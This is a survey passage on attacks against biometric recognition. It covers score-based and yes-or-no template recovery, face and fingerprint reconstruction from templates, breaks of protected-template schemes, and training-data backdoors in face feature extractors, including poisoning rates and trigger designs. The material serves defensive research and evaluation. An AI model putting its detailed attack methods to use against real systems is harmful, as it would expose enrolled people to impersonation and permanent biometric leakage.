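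How much quantisation slows an attack on a real product depends on the size of the steps. Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), a guide for laboratories that certify security products, gives an example that assumes quantisation makes hill climbing 100 times slower. The attack then takes 50,000 tries instead of 500, or about nine days at 15 seconds per try.

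### Scores from face matchers

Hill climbing also works on faces. Galbally, McCool and Marcel (2009) attacked a system based on eigenfaces, which describes each face as a mixture of standard face-like images. Their program started from the range of features in other people and used the system's scores to adapt that range to the victim. It got into more than 85% of the accounts. *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* (2010) reports the same success rate for a second system, which analyses parts of the face separately.

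Neural extractors have made the scores more revealing, because cosine similarity is a simple formula. Take the three-number template (2, 1, 2) from the first section, which has length 3. If an attacker submits (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the scores are 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. These are the template's numbers divided by its length, and cosine similarity ignores length, so the attacker has everything the matcher uses without any hill climbing. With 512 numbers, 512 suitable submissions give 512 equations, which a computer can solve immediately.

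Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, compared the two approaches on the widely used extractors ArcFace and FaceNet. For matchers that report squared distance instead of cosine similarity, 513 tries were enough to recover the template almost exactly. After 4,000 tries, hill climbing was still at an average squared distance of about 0.33 from the template. That would usually be close enough to be accepted, since the thresholds at an FMR of 0.1% were 1.18 and 0.97.

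*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), a second paper from the same team, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, reduced the number of tries to about 50. Faces vary much more in some directions of the embedding space than in others, so a few dozen well-chosen submissions capture most of what distinguishes one person from another. To find these directions, the attacker needs a large collection of embeddings from the same extractor.

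### When the matcher returns only yes or no

Random scores stopped the fingerprint attack, but hiding the scores entirely does not protect an embedding. In the picture used for master faces, the matcher accepts every point inside a circle around the template. The attacker guesses until the matcher accepts an embedding, which takes 1/FMR tries on average. The attacker then moves outwards until the matcher rejects a point, and finds the edge of the circle by repeatedly halving the gap between the last accepted and last rejected points.

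Every point on the edge is equally far from the template. Three such points are enough to find the centre of an ordinary circle, and 513 are enough for a 512-number embedding under squared distance. With 20 tries per point, the total is

1/FMR + 20 × 513

which comes to 11,260 tries at an FMR of 0.1%. In their later tests, Rahimi and colleagues recovered between 97.6% and 100% of templates this way, with an error below 1% of the threshold. They then reduced the total to about 2,000 tries by using a neural network that generates faces. Many embeddings fit a small number of edge points, but few of those belong to a realistic face.

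The shorter attack needs a working copy of the target's extractor, with access to its internal calculations. The tests also used lenient thresholds, with false match rates of 1% and 0.1%. At NIST's current maximum rate of 1 in 10,000, just finding the first accepted embedding would take about 10,000 tries on average.

By then the attacker has already got into the account. They use the remaining tries to steal the template, which may also open the victim's accounts on other systems. This makes the attack more of a privacy threat than a quick way into one account. It works even if the system never decrypts the stored template, a form of protection that the next section covers.

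### Limiting the number of tries

An attempt limit works against all these searches if it stops them rather than just slowing them down. With Uludag's example limit of 20 failures a day, an attack that needs 200 tries takes ten days. In a Common Criteria example, an account locks for an hour after three failures, so an attack of 500 tries takes about a week, or three weeks if the attacker can reach the device only a third of the time. The newest score attack needs 50 tries, which would take about 17 hours under the same rule. A device that requires a passcode after five failures, as Apple's do, stops the search almost immediately.

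A limit on failed attempts may never be reached in the yes-or-no attack if the counter resets after each success, because many of the attempts after the first match succeed. Rahimi and colleagues suggest watching for series of attempts that seem designed to find the boundary between acceptance and rejection. They also propose adding noise to scores and decisions or varying the threshold slightly, but they have not tested these defences.

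### Getting to the matcher

In a real product, getting access to the matcher may be the hardest part of the attack. A person in front of a phone can't submit a list of 512 chosen numbers, and the phone doesn't display a score.

Common Criteria notes that hill climbing requires access to both the matcher's input and its output, while brute force requires only the input. The attacker may have to take apart several copies of the product to find these access points. If the product encrypts the score, the attacker may have to infer it from the chip's power consumption or response time. The guide allows one to two months for this work. In its quantisation example, the attack itself takes about nine days, so a simulation would leave out most of the effort. These estimates are also illustrative, but they show why an attack that needs few tries can still take a lot of effort.

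Uludag acknowledges that the fingerprint attack would not work against an encrypted channel unless the attacker had the key. But Rahimi and colleagues assume an attacker at the legitimate end of the channel, who controls the sensor or has access to the extractor and can submit arbitrary features to the matcher. The attacker could be an insider, a dishonest supplier or someone who has installed a Trojan extractor.

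An attacker who submits whole images doesn't have to write features. Uludag describes an experiment in which Andy Adler started with an arbitrary face, repeatedly added small amounts of standard face-like images, and kept the changes that raised the score. After about 4,000 tries, three commercial systems gave very high match scores. Adler needed the scores and a way to submit thousands of images, but didn't need to know the template format.

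### Rebuilding a fingerprint from its minutiae

Template inversion starts from stored features instead of scores. It reconstructs an image from which the extractor will produce similar features, so an attacker can use the image without writing to the link between the extractor and the matcher.

Vendors long maintained that a fingerprint image could not be rebuilt from a template. According to Adler, they argued that a template records minutiae rather than the image, covers only a small part of the image, takes up just a few hundred bytes and uses a secret format. The first three arguments show that a template loses information, but an attacker doesn't need the original image. Any image with the right minutiae in the right places may be enough. The format is also hard to keep secret where governments want different companies' systems to read each other's templates.

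An early program by Hill drew line patterns that looked nothing like a fingerprint but resembled the ridges closely enough for the matcher to accept them. Ross and colleagues, whose work Uludag summarises, produced more realistic prints. A minutia points along its ridge, so three neighbouring minutiae indicate roughly how the ridges run in the triangle between them. Their program used such triangles to estimate the ridge flow across the whole print, then drew ridges along it. In a test with 2,000 prints, a commercial system accepted about 23% of the rebuilt images.

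In 2007 Cappelli, Lumini, Maio and Maltoni published a method for rebuilding realistic fingerprints from templates in a standard format. A 2011 Common Criteria guide described it as the only efficient system of its kind in the literature. According to the guide, developing such software takes experts, but an attacker might obtain it from somebody else. The software also lets an attacker run hill climbing on images. Each try takes a little longer, but the attacker no longer needs to know the template format.

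Adler notes that encrypting stored templates makes them harder to invert, but that an ordinary system has to decrypt them for matching, and an attacker can steal them then.

### Rebuilding a face from its embedding

Older face templates were easy to reverse because many extractors essentially multiplied the image by a fixed matrix, and, as Adler explains, a standard calculation approximately undoes this. A neural extractor applies many steps that have no such simple inverse.

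Researchers therefore train a second network, an inverter, to produce a face from an embedding. They run the extractor on a large collection of public photographs to get pairs of embeddings and faces. Training adjusts the inverter until the face it produces resembles the original photograph and has a similar embedding. The victim doesn't need to be in the collection. According to *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), early inverters learned to generate the whole face themselves, while most newer ones learn only to control an existing face generator.

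An attacker can also search for a matching face without training an inverter. Rahimi and colleagues used an existing method that adjusts a face generator's input until the embedding of the generated face is close to the stolen template. They applied it to 300 people's templates, which they had recovered using only yes-or-no answers. The table shows how often the rebuilt faces matched at an FMR of 0.1%. "Other photo" means that the system held a different picture of the same person. For "other extractor", they tested faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates on FaceNet, and vice versa.

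| Template | Same photo, same extractor | Other photo, same extractor | Same photo, other extractor | Other photo, other extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99% | 77.3% | 69% | 55% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 95% | 48.6% | 33.6% |

The last column is most relevant to an attacker who steals a template from one company and uses it at another. Even its lower figure, 33.6%, is 336 times the FMR.

Newer inverters do better, at least on easy photographs. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) supplements the template with information about the eyes, nose and mouth from a general image model. *LBFTI* (2026) uses separate networks for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another to assemble the face. It also compares the two methods, using inverters trained on ArcFace and testing the reconstructed faces against other photos of the same people at an FMR of 0.1%. On LFW, the standard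 collection used for master faces, faces from *CLIP-FTI* matched 62.8% of the time on ArcFace and 39.0% on a different extractor, ElasticFace. Faces from *LBFTI* matched 95.1% and 94.1% of the time.

The rates for *LBFTI* fell to 33.0% and 24.9% on AgeDB, a collection with large differences in age, lighting and pose. Some genuine pairs of photographs in such a collection won't match either, so the inverter may not account for the whole drop. The results also depend on which extractor produced the template. With templates from ElasticFace, the match rates on LFW were only about 74% on both extractors. As with the master faces, all these rates are for image files, not for attacks on a product.

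The attacker may also not know which extractor produced a stolen template, which is a different problem from using a rebuilt face on another system. Two extractors can recognise the same face but describe it with completely different numbers, so an inverter trained on one can't rebuild faces from the other's templates. Shen and colleagues gave templates from other extractors to four inverters trained on ArcFace. At an FMR of 0.1%, the resulting faces in most cases matched the original photographs about 0.1% of the time, which is no better than chance.

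One inverter rebuilds faces from templates by combining five networks, each trained on templates from a different extractor. A sixth network estimates which of the five types a new template most resembles and weights the five networks' outputs accordingly. For six extractors not used in training, the rebuilt faces matched the original photo 25% to 37% of the time and other photos of the same person 15% to 17% of the time. For the five extractors used in training, the ranges were 88% to 99% and 41% to 57%. Keeping the extractor secret therefore reduces the risk from a stolen template but doesn't eliminate it.

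## Proofs and attacks on protected templates

People can't replace their faces or fingerprints after a leak the way they can replace their passwords. If a thief can rebuild a face or fingerprint from a stolen template, the victim stays exposed at every company that uses the same trait.

The standard way to protect passwords is to store a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse, and compare hashes at login. This works because the user types exactly the same password each time. Two readings of the same finger always differ a little, and even a tiny change in the input gives a completely different hash, so their hashes would not match. Template protection schemes try to hide the template as a hash would while tolerating these differences.

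*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for protected templates from the international standard ISO/IEC 24745. Irreversibility means that nobody should be able to extract biometric information from a protected template. Revocability means that the system can replace a leaked template with a new one from the same face or finger. Unlinkability means that someone who holds one protected template from a bank and another from a gym can't tell whether they belong to the same person.

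### Repeatable distortions

Ratha and colleagues, the IBM group that described the eight points of attack, proposed cancelable biometrics, which distorts the biometric data in a repeatable way. At enrolment the system picks a key that determines the distortion, distorts the image or the features, and stores only the result. At recognition it distorts the new sample with the same key and compares it with the stored version. If the stored version leaks, the system cancels it and enrols the person again with another key.

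PolyProtect is a recent method of this kind for face embeddings. It turns each group of five numbers v from the embedding into a single number p, using five coefficients c and five exponents e from the key:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

A simpler version uses groups of two and the rule p = 3v₁ − 2v₂². The pair (0.5, 0.4) gives 1.5 − 0.32 = 1.18, and the pair (0.4, 0.1) gives 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.18. Someone who knows the rule and sees 1.18 can't tell which pair produced it. In the full method, an embedding of 512 numbers yields as few as 103 equations, which have infinitely many solutions, so an attacker can't calculate the original.

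The argument is sound, but an impostor needs only an embedding close enough to the original to pass the matcher. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, searched for such embeddings with a pre-image attack, which looks for any input that produces roughly the stored output. Their attacker knows the key and uses an ordinary optimisation program to adjust a guessed embedding until its protected version points in nearly the same direction as the stolen template. With random keys, 68.5% to 100% of the recovered embeddings matched the originals at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. An earlier evaluation had made PolyProtect look safer because its program minimised the straight-line distance between the templates instead of the angle.

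As a remedy, the team's system picks a random key, tries to invert the resulting template, and repeats this with new keys until the recovered embedding would be rejected even at a very lenient FMR of 20%. The table shows results at an FMR of 0.1% for one extractor and the recommended setting, in which neighbouring groups share three of their five numbers. "Inverted" is the share of attacks that succeeded, and "refused" is the share of genuine comparisons that the system wrongly rejected.

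| Images | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Refused, no protection | Refused, random keys | Refused, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled photographs | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Phone videos | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Infrared videos in a car | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

Selecting keys therefore stops nearly all the attacks but causes more wrong refusals. It is also slow: for the controlled photographs, the program rejected about 440 keys per person and took about 30 minutes to find a good one. The refusal rates may be optimistic, because different people had different keys in these comparisons, and an impostor who had stolen the victim's key might match more than 0.1% of the time.

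The selected keys are only known to resist the program used to select them. That program replaced a weaker one, and a stronger one may be found. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues therefore define their worst-case attacker as the most powerful found so far.

Separate keys also cause a practical problem for the aid agencies that the project is meant to serve. An agency wants to find people who have enrolled twice to collect more than their share, but two templates of the same face look unrelated if they were made with different keys. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that templates can still resist inversion when everyone shares a single well-chosen key. The agency could then search for duplicates without removing the protection, but it would give up unlinkability inside its own database. It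 would also need a different key from other agencies to keep templates unlinkable between them.

### Binding a key to noisy features

Other schemes lock a random key with the person's features, so that a similar reading can unlock it. The system stores the locked key and a hash for checking the result, but not the key or the features.

Fuzzy commitment, which Juels and Wattenberg proposed in 1999, combines a key with biometric features using an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a receiver can repair wrong ones. Suppose the key is 10 and the code repeats each bit three times, giving 111 000. If the finger's features are 101 110, the system stores a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 010 110.

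A later reading of the finger is 100 110, with one bit wrong. Comparing it with the stored string in the same way gives 110 000, and a majority vote in each group restores the key, 10. A stranger with the features 010 011 gets 000 101, which decodes to 01, and the hash shows this is the wrong key.

The votes can leak information. Adler (2004), in *Vulnerabilities in biometric encryption systems*, examined an older scheme by Soutar and colleagues that also spreads each key bit over several places. A vote of five to nil indicates a better match than three to two, so anyone who holds the template can add up the margins and use the total as a similarity score for hill climbing. Adler built a simplified version for faces, with a 20-bit key spread over 100 places. The attack produced an image that got 96 places right, while other pictures of the enrolled person typically got 82 to 86. An attacker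 could guess a 20-bit key in about a million tries, so the experiment demonstrates the leak but does not break a realistic system.

Fuzzy commitment can have the same weakness. Tams, Mihăilescu and Munk warn in *Security Considerations in Minutiae-based Fuzzy Vaults* that designers often split a long string of features into chunks to suit the available codes, which lets an attacker score the chunks separately.

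Fuzzy commitment needs a feature string of fixed length, but a finger gives an unordered list of minutiae that changes from one reading to the next. In 2002, Juels and Sudan designed the fuzzy vault for such lists. It hides the key in a polynomial.

For a small example, let the polynomial be the line y = 2x + 3, so that the key consists of the numbers 2 and 3. The finger has minutiae at positions 1, 4, 6 and 8. The system calculates the height of the line at each of them, which gives four genuine points:

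(1, 5), (4, 11), (6, 15), (8, 19)

It then adds decoys at the other positions, taking care that they miss the line:

(2, 13), (3, 6), (5, 17), (7, 8), (9, 12), (10, 4)

The vault consists of all ten points, sorted by position, and a hash of the key. The system deletes the line and the list of genuine positions.

Later the owner presents the finger, and the reader finds minutiae at 1, 6 and 7, missing two real ones and adding a false one at 7. The system picks out the points (1, 5), (6, 15) and (7, 8) and draws a line through each pair of points. The first two points give a slope of (15 − 5) / (6 − 1) = 2 and a height of 3 at x = 0, and the hash confirms the key. The false minutia doesn't prevent the system from recovering the key, because it needs only two correct points.

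A thief without the finger has to guess. The ten points form 45 pairs, and six of these consist of two genuine points, so a random pair works once in 7.5 guesses on average. Real vaults contain more points, and their polynomials need more than two points to pin them down. They also use a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so a thief can't plot the points and look for a curve. Tams analysed a fingerprint vault with 24 genuine points among 224, in which it takes nine correct points to recover the polynomial. The average number of guesses is

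C(224, 9) / C(24, 9) ≈ 2.5 billion

A desktop computer with four processor cores had a 50% chance of success within 49 minutes. Requiring 12 points would increase that time to 6.6 months, but would also reduce the share of genuine attempts that open the vault from 75% to 51%.

Dodis and colleagues developed a more general tool, the fuzzy extractor. It derives the key from the features themselves and publishes helper data, which lets anyone with a similar reading reproduce the key. They proved that if the features are unpredictable enough to begin with, the key looks almost random to anyone who has only the helper data, however much computing power they have.

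No proof about the scheme can establish that condition, because it concerns people's fingers and faces. Adler made the same point about the fuzzy vault, whose proof assumes random data. But fingerprints have a regular structure, and designers have to place the decoys away from the real minutiae. Adler suspected that hill climbing might exploit this but couldn't demonstrate an attack.

### The limit set by false matches

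A thief can try other people's fingerprints on a stolen vault instead of guessing its points. Tams calls this a false-accept attack. The nine-point vault wrongly opened in 27 of 4,856 comparisons between different fingers, or 0.56%. At that rate, a thief who tries 124 prints has an even chance of opening the vault. Trying them takes about six seconds on the computer that needed 49 minutes to guess the points.

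The 12-point vault had no false matches in the same 4,856 comparisons, but its true FMR could still be as high as 0.06% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, the false-accept attack would take 54 seconds, compared with 6.6 months for guessing.

Changing the vault's mathematics cannot remove this limit. A usable scheme must accept readings that differ from the enrolled one by a normal amount, and the FMR measures how often a stranger's reading falls within that tolerance. A thief who has everything needed to run the check can test strangers' samples offline without limit, so Tams and colleagues conclude that the security of a fingerprint vault is "essentially equal" to 1/FMR. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, even a 128-bit key gives only the 13 bits of protection calculated earlier.

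They recommend using at least five fingers. If two fingers each have an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and false matches are independent, a thief who must match both at once needs about a million tries. If the thief can split the vault into one part for each finger, about 2,000 tries are enough, so the design must prevent this. A password also makes the attack harder, but users can forget it or choose a weak one.

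### Comparing two stolen vaults

Fuzzy vaults can also fail the unlinkability requirement. Suppose the same finger is enrolled at two companies and a thief steals both vaults. Each system chose its decoys at random, so when the thief lays one vault over the other, the genuine minutiae tend to coincide and the decoys don't. In 2008 Kholmatov and Yanikoglu used this correlation attack on 200 pairs of vaults and opened 59% of them, taking 50 seconds on average. Tams estimated that guessing points in a single vault of that type would take about 80 hours on one processor core.

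Tams prevents the comparison by rounding every minutia to a fixed grid and putting a decoy at each unused place, as in the small example with positions 1 to 10. With 242 grid positions and six directions, every vault contains the same 1,452 places, so an attacker can't use the overlap between vaults to tell which places are genuine.

The grid does not stop the false-accept attack. In a version that requires nine correct points, guessing takes about 2^47 tries, but the measured FMR is 0.02%, so trying about 3,500 ordinary prints gives an even chance of a false accept. By the earlier calculation, that takes about six minutes on four cores. This version accepted 80% of genuine attempts, but that figure is optimistic because Tams lined up each new print with the unprotected original, which a real system would no longer have.

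### Matching encrypted embeddings

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers, so the system no longer has to decrypt templates for matching.

In a toy version, the template is (2, 1, 2). The key holder adds the secret numbers 40, 17 and 65, so the database stores (42, 18, 67). A visitor's embedding, simplified to ones and minus ones, is (1, −1, 1). The database server calculates 42 − 18 + 67 = 91 without learning the template. The key holder does the same sum with the secret numbers, 40 − 17 + 65 = 88, and subtracts it from 91. The result, 3, is the correct score, since the original template gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. Real schemes don't need a separate list of secret numbers for each template, and their security depends on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard.

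Encrypted comparison is slow. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) reports that a single comparison took 295 to 299 seconds with encryption and 0.003 seconds without it, although the scores were practically identical.

Kim and colleagues' system, IDFace, makes matching encrypted face templates much faster by simplifying the embeddings. It replaces the largest entries of each embedding with 1 or −1 and the rest with 0, so matching needs only additions and subtractions, which are faster than multiplications on encrypted numbers. It also packs several templates into each encrypted number.

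In its fastest setting, IDFace searched a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, compared with 63 milliseconds for an unprotected search. An earlier method took 49 seconds on the same computer. At an FMR of 0.1% on a difficult collection of photographs, the fastest setting raised wrong refusals from 1.6% to 2.2%, while a slower setting, which took 753 milliseconds, raised them only to 1.7%.

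IDFace encrypts the database but not the visitor's embedding, so the database server can read it. The system in *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) encrypts both. It searches tens of thousands of templates in less than a second on one graphics processor, or about half a million on a cluster of up to eight.

IDFace keeps the database and the decryption key on separate servers. A thief who copies only the database can't learn anything useful from it unless the encryption fails. The thief also can't run a false-accept attack offline, because reading the scores requires the key. An impostor can present ordinary faces to the live system and will succeed at a rate equal to the false match rate (FMR), but the operator can limit the number of tries.

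This protection applies when a database is stolen. An insider who can keep sending queries to a working system is harder to stop. *A Framework for Analyzing Template Security and Privacy in Biometric Authentication Systems*, by Simoens, Bringer and colleagues, showed this with a 2007 protocol that Bringer co-designed. The protocol divides the work between an authentication server, a database and a matcher that holds the decryption key. Its security proof assumes that all three are "honest but curious", meaning that they may read whatever passes through them but always follow the rules. Simoens and colleagues considered a server that does not follow the rules.

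Suppose a template has six bits and the matcher accepts up to two differences. Normally the server combines the encrypted template with an encrypted sample and sends the encrypted differences to the matcher. The malicious server instead sends three copies of the template's first encrypted bit, followed by three encrypted zeros. If the bit is 1, the matcher counts three differences and rejects. If it is 0, the matcher counts none and accepts. By repeating this for each bit, the server learns the whole template in six queries. It can also disguise the copies so that the matcher does not detect them.

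Simoens and colleagues suggest having the sensor sign its data and the database combine the sample with the template, so that the server never handles the template alone. This protection fails if the server and the database work together. The yes-or-no attack by Rahimi and colleagues also threatens encrypted matching.

### Why a Trojan extractor still works

All these schemes start from the output of the feature extractor. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues see an advantage in methods like PolyProtect because a designer can add them as a module after the extractor. However, a Trojan extractor receives the image before any protection applies.

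Suppose the attacker stands at the camera and the Trojan outputs the victim's embedding. A cancelable scheme distorts that embedding with the victim's key, as it would for the victim, and finds a match. Similarly, a fuzzy vault opens when given the victim's minutiae, and an encrypted matcher calculates a high score.

Template protection can make the attack harder to prepare, because a stolen template no longer gives the attacker the victim's features. But the extractor processes the victim's face at every login, so a Trojan in the extractor can record the features and reuse them.

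Running the extractor on encrypted images doesn't stop a backdoor either. CryptoFace, a system described by De Micheli and colleagues, encrypts the face image on the user's device and runs the neural network on the encrypted image. This hides the face from the server, but the network still performs the calculation its weights specify, so if those weights contain a backdoor, an encrypted picture of the trigger will activate it.

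## Training experiments that plant a backdoor in a face feature extractor

*Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of dishonest supplier that can plant a backdoor in a feature extractor during training. A data supplier can add altered pictures to the training set but cannot control how the customer trains the network. A model supplier trains the network and delivers the finished weights, so it can also change the training procedure. An attack that needs only poisoned data is more worrying because the attacker needs less access and the customer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the network.

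### How poisoning ties a trigger to a region of the embedding space

During training, an extractor has an extra final layer, the head, which stores one direction in the embedding space for each person in the training set. The network compares each photograph's embedding with every stored direction. Training then adjusts the weights so that the embedding points more towards the right person's direction and away from the others. The adjustments aim to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. In simplified form, the loss for a photograph labelled as person y is

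loss = −ln( e^(s·cos θ_y) / Σ_j e^(s·cos θ_j) )

where θ_j is the angle between the embedding and person j's direction, and s is a fixed scale. ArcFace and similar methods add a margin to this formula, which forces each person's photographs into a tighter cluster. After training, the developer discards the head and keeps the part that outputs embeddings.

Suppose the training set contains only two people, Ben and Carl, and the scale is 10. The embedding of a photograph of Ben has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with Ben's direction and 0.1 with Carl's, so the loss is about 0.001. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a coloured square, to the photograph and changes its label to Carl. If the embedding stays the same, the loss rises to −ln(e^1 / (e^8 + e^1)), or about 7.

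Ben's clean pictures still carry his name, so moving all his pictures towards Carl's direction would not solve the problem. In a real training set, the poisoned pictures also show many people who have nothing in common except the trigger. The network therefore learns to move the embedding of any face with the trigger towards Carl's direction. This reserves a region of the embedding space for people who show the trigger, and the effect remains after the developer discards the head. Carl can be anyone in the training set and never has to use the finished system.

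This method is called poison-label because the attacker falsifies labels. In the clean-label method, the attacker adds the trigger only to Carl's photographs and leaves the labels unchanged. Someone checking names against faces would find no mistakes, but the network can also recognise these pictures by Carl's face, so training does less to make it rely on the trigger.

Triggers come in two main types. A patch, such as a small square or a pair of glasses, covers a limited area, while a diffuse trigger, such as a faint wave pattern, covers the whole face. A person can wear or hold a patch. A wave pattern is hard to produce on a live face, so an attacker would probably have to add it to an injected image or a printed photograph.

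### One-to-one, all-to-one and master-face backdoors

Backdoors in extractors differ in who can impersonate whom, and in whether someone has to prepare the database first.

| Backdoor | Effect | Insider needed at enrolment? |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One chosen attacker, showing the trigger, matches one chosen victim | No |
| All-to-one | Anyone showing the trigger matches anyone else showing it | Yes |
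| Master-face | Anyone showing the trigger matches many ordinary users | No |

An attacker planting a one-to-one backdoor has to choose both people before training and include pictures of them in the training data. This suits an attack on a particular executive, but not on customers who will enrol next year. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) looks for backdoors in open-set systems by comparing two extractors.

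An all-to-one backdoor works for people the network has never seen. No ordinary user has a template in the reserved region of the embedding space, so an insider puts one there by enrolling while showing the trigger. Afterwards, anyone who shows the trigger can log in as the insider. The attackers gain only the insider's access rights, but any number of them can use those rights, and the log will record each login under the insider's name.

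A master-face backdoor would be the most dangerous of the three, since it needs neither an insider nor a victim chosen in advance. Guo and colleagues reported one in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021). Their network took two photographs as input and classified whether they showed the same person. They trained it to output a match whenever one of the photographs showed the attacker, so the attacker's face served as the trigger. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for a success rate above 90%, with 94% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full control of the training.

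A network that judges pairs can accept any pair, but an extractor must place each face at a single point, and the matcher only measures how close two points are. Suppose the templates of n users are all at right angles to each other, which is roughly true of strangers in an embedding of 512 numbers. The point equally close to all of them has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each, which is 0.5 for four users but only 0.1 for a hundred. With a threshold of 0.3, no point can match more than 11 such users, since 1/0.3² is about 11.1. Real templates are unevenly spread, so a good master face may match more people than this. But a backdoor can't put one face close to everyone unless it also moves everyone's templates closer together, and an extractor that did so would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

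### From fixed lists of people to open-set recognition

Most early experiments attacked classifiers that choose from a fixed list of names. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues (2017) used one particular face as the trigger and planted a backdoor with only 5 poisoned samples among about 600,000. Wenger and colleagues (2021) tested wearable objects as triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, using 3,205 photographs of them. They found that real objects could also work, but success depended heavily on where on the face people wore them.

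Recent attacks on classifiers are very reliable. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes backdoors in networks trained on 1,595 people. With 500 poisoned images, the network gave the attacker's chosen name to an average of 99.19% of pictures with the trigger and classified 98.34% of clean pictures correctly. Another version responded only to two triggers together. The attack succeeded 99.95% of the time with both triggers but 1.2% of the time with one, so a tester who happened to find one trigger would probably notice nothing.

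These results do not carry over directly to open-set systems, which have no output for the victim's name. In a classifier, a poisoned picture only has to score higher for that name than for any other. In an open-set system, two embeddings have to be close enough to pass a threshold, which is a stricter condition.

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether the older attacks would still work. They planted backdoors in networks that classified between 5 and 100 people, then used the networks as open-set extractors. Even without the trigger, these extractors were too inaccurate for practical use. For example, an ArcFace network trained on 100 people, with a hat as the trigger, wrongly rejected 41.0% of genuine comparisons on LFW at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. With the trigger present, it failed to link the wearer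 to the target 26.4% of the time.

Training on so few people may explain much of this failure. When the same type of network was trained on only 5 people, it rejected 97.9% of genuine comparisons, so more training data clearly helped. Commercial extractors are trained on thousands of people. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoored classifier makes a bad extractor, but it doesn't show that poisoning fails when someone trains a proper extractor.

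Voth and colleagues solved the problem by changing the loss. In the bachelor thesis *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Dane (2023) explains that one part of the new loss keeps the extractor's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent, and the other teaches it the malicious behaviour when the trigger is present. Dane calls the attack highly effective on open-set systems, and the 2025 experiments extended it to several recognition models with both physical and digital triggers. Only someone who controls the training can change the loss, so a dishonest model supplier could carry out this attack, but someone who only sells photographs could not.

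### Backdoors from poisoned data alone

In a version of their paper expanded in January 2026, Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained clean versions of five extractors (GhostFaceNet, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet), then continued training them on poisoned images with the usual large-margin loss. They measured how often two different people matched when both had the trigger, using seven photo datasets.

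The all-to-one backdoor with falsified labels succeeded all or nearly all of the time on all five architectures. The clean-label method was much less reliable. On GhostFaceNet, it succeeded between 0.5% and 7.3% of the time with a small patch, and between 9.4% and 33.9% with a wave pattern.

The backdoors did little harm to ordinary accuracy. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on a difficult collection, wrong refusals on GhostFaceNet fell from 30.7% to 26.3% with a small-patch backdoor, perhaps because of the extra training. On MobileFaceNet, they rose from 15.3% to 20.1%. A customer might notice that increase by comparing the model with the clean version, but would have no reason for suspicion after receiving only the backdoored one.

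Master-face backdoors, which are meant to bring the trigger's embedding close to everyone's, largely failed. Le Roux and colleagues tried to plant them by putting the trigger on pictures of many people and shuffling the labels. The highest success rate was 15.2%, from GhostFaceNet on a dataset that compares frontal faces with profiles. The same network reached only 0.9% on LFW. The highest rates came from the networks that had learned their ordinary task least well.

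The shuffled labels did lead the network to place all faces with the trigger in a similar position, because such a face could belong to anyone. An all-to-one backdoor requires this. When both people had the trigger, these extractors matched them 95.5% to 100% of the time.

The main experiments altered 5% of the training pictures. To see how few altered pictures the attack needs, Le Roux and colleagues then reduced that share step by step for the small patch on MobileFaceNet. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the seven collections.

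| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 1 in 200 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4–4.2% |

The collapse between the last two rows probably occurs because poisoned pictures appear too rarely during training. The network adjusts its weights after each batch of 1,024 pictures. At a rate of 0.0005, about every second batch contains a poisoned picture. At 0.0001, only about every tenth does, and Le Roux and colleagues think that the network forgets the trigger in between. The limit may therefore differ for other batch sizes, and they tested only one extractor and one trigger. Chen's five samples amounted to a rate of about 0.000008, far below the point of collapse here, but in a classifier and with a different kind of trigger.

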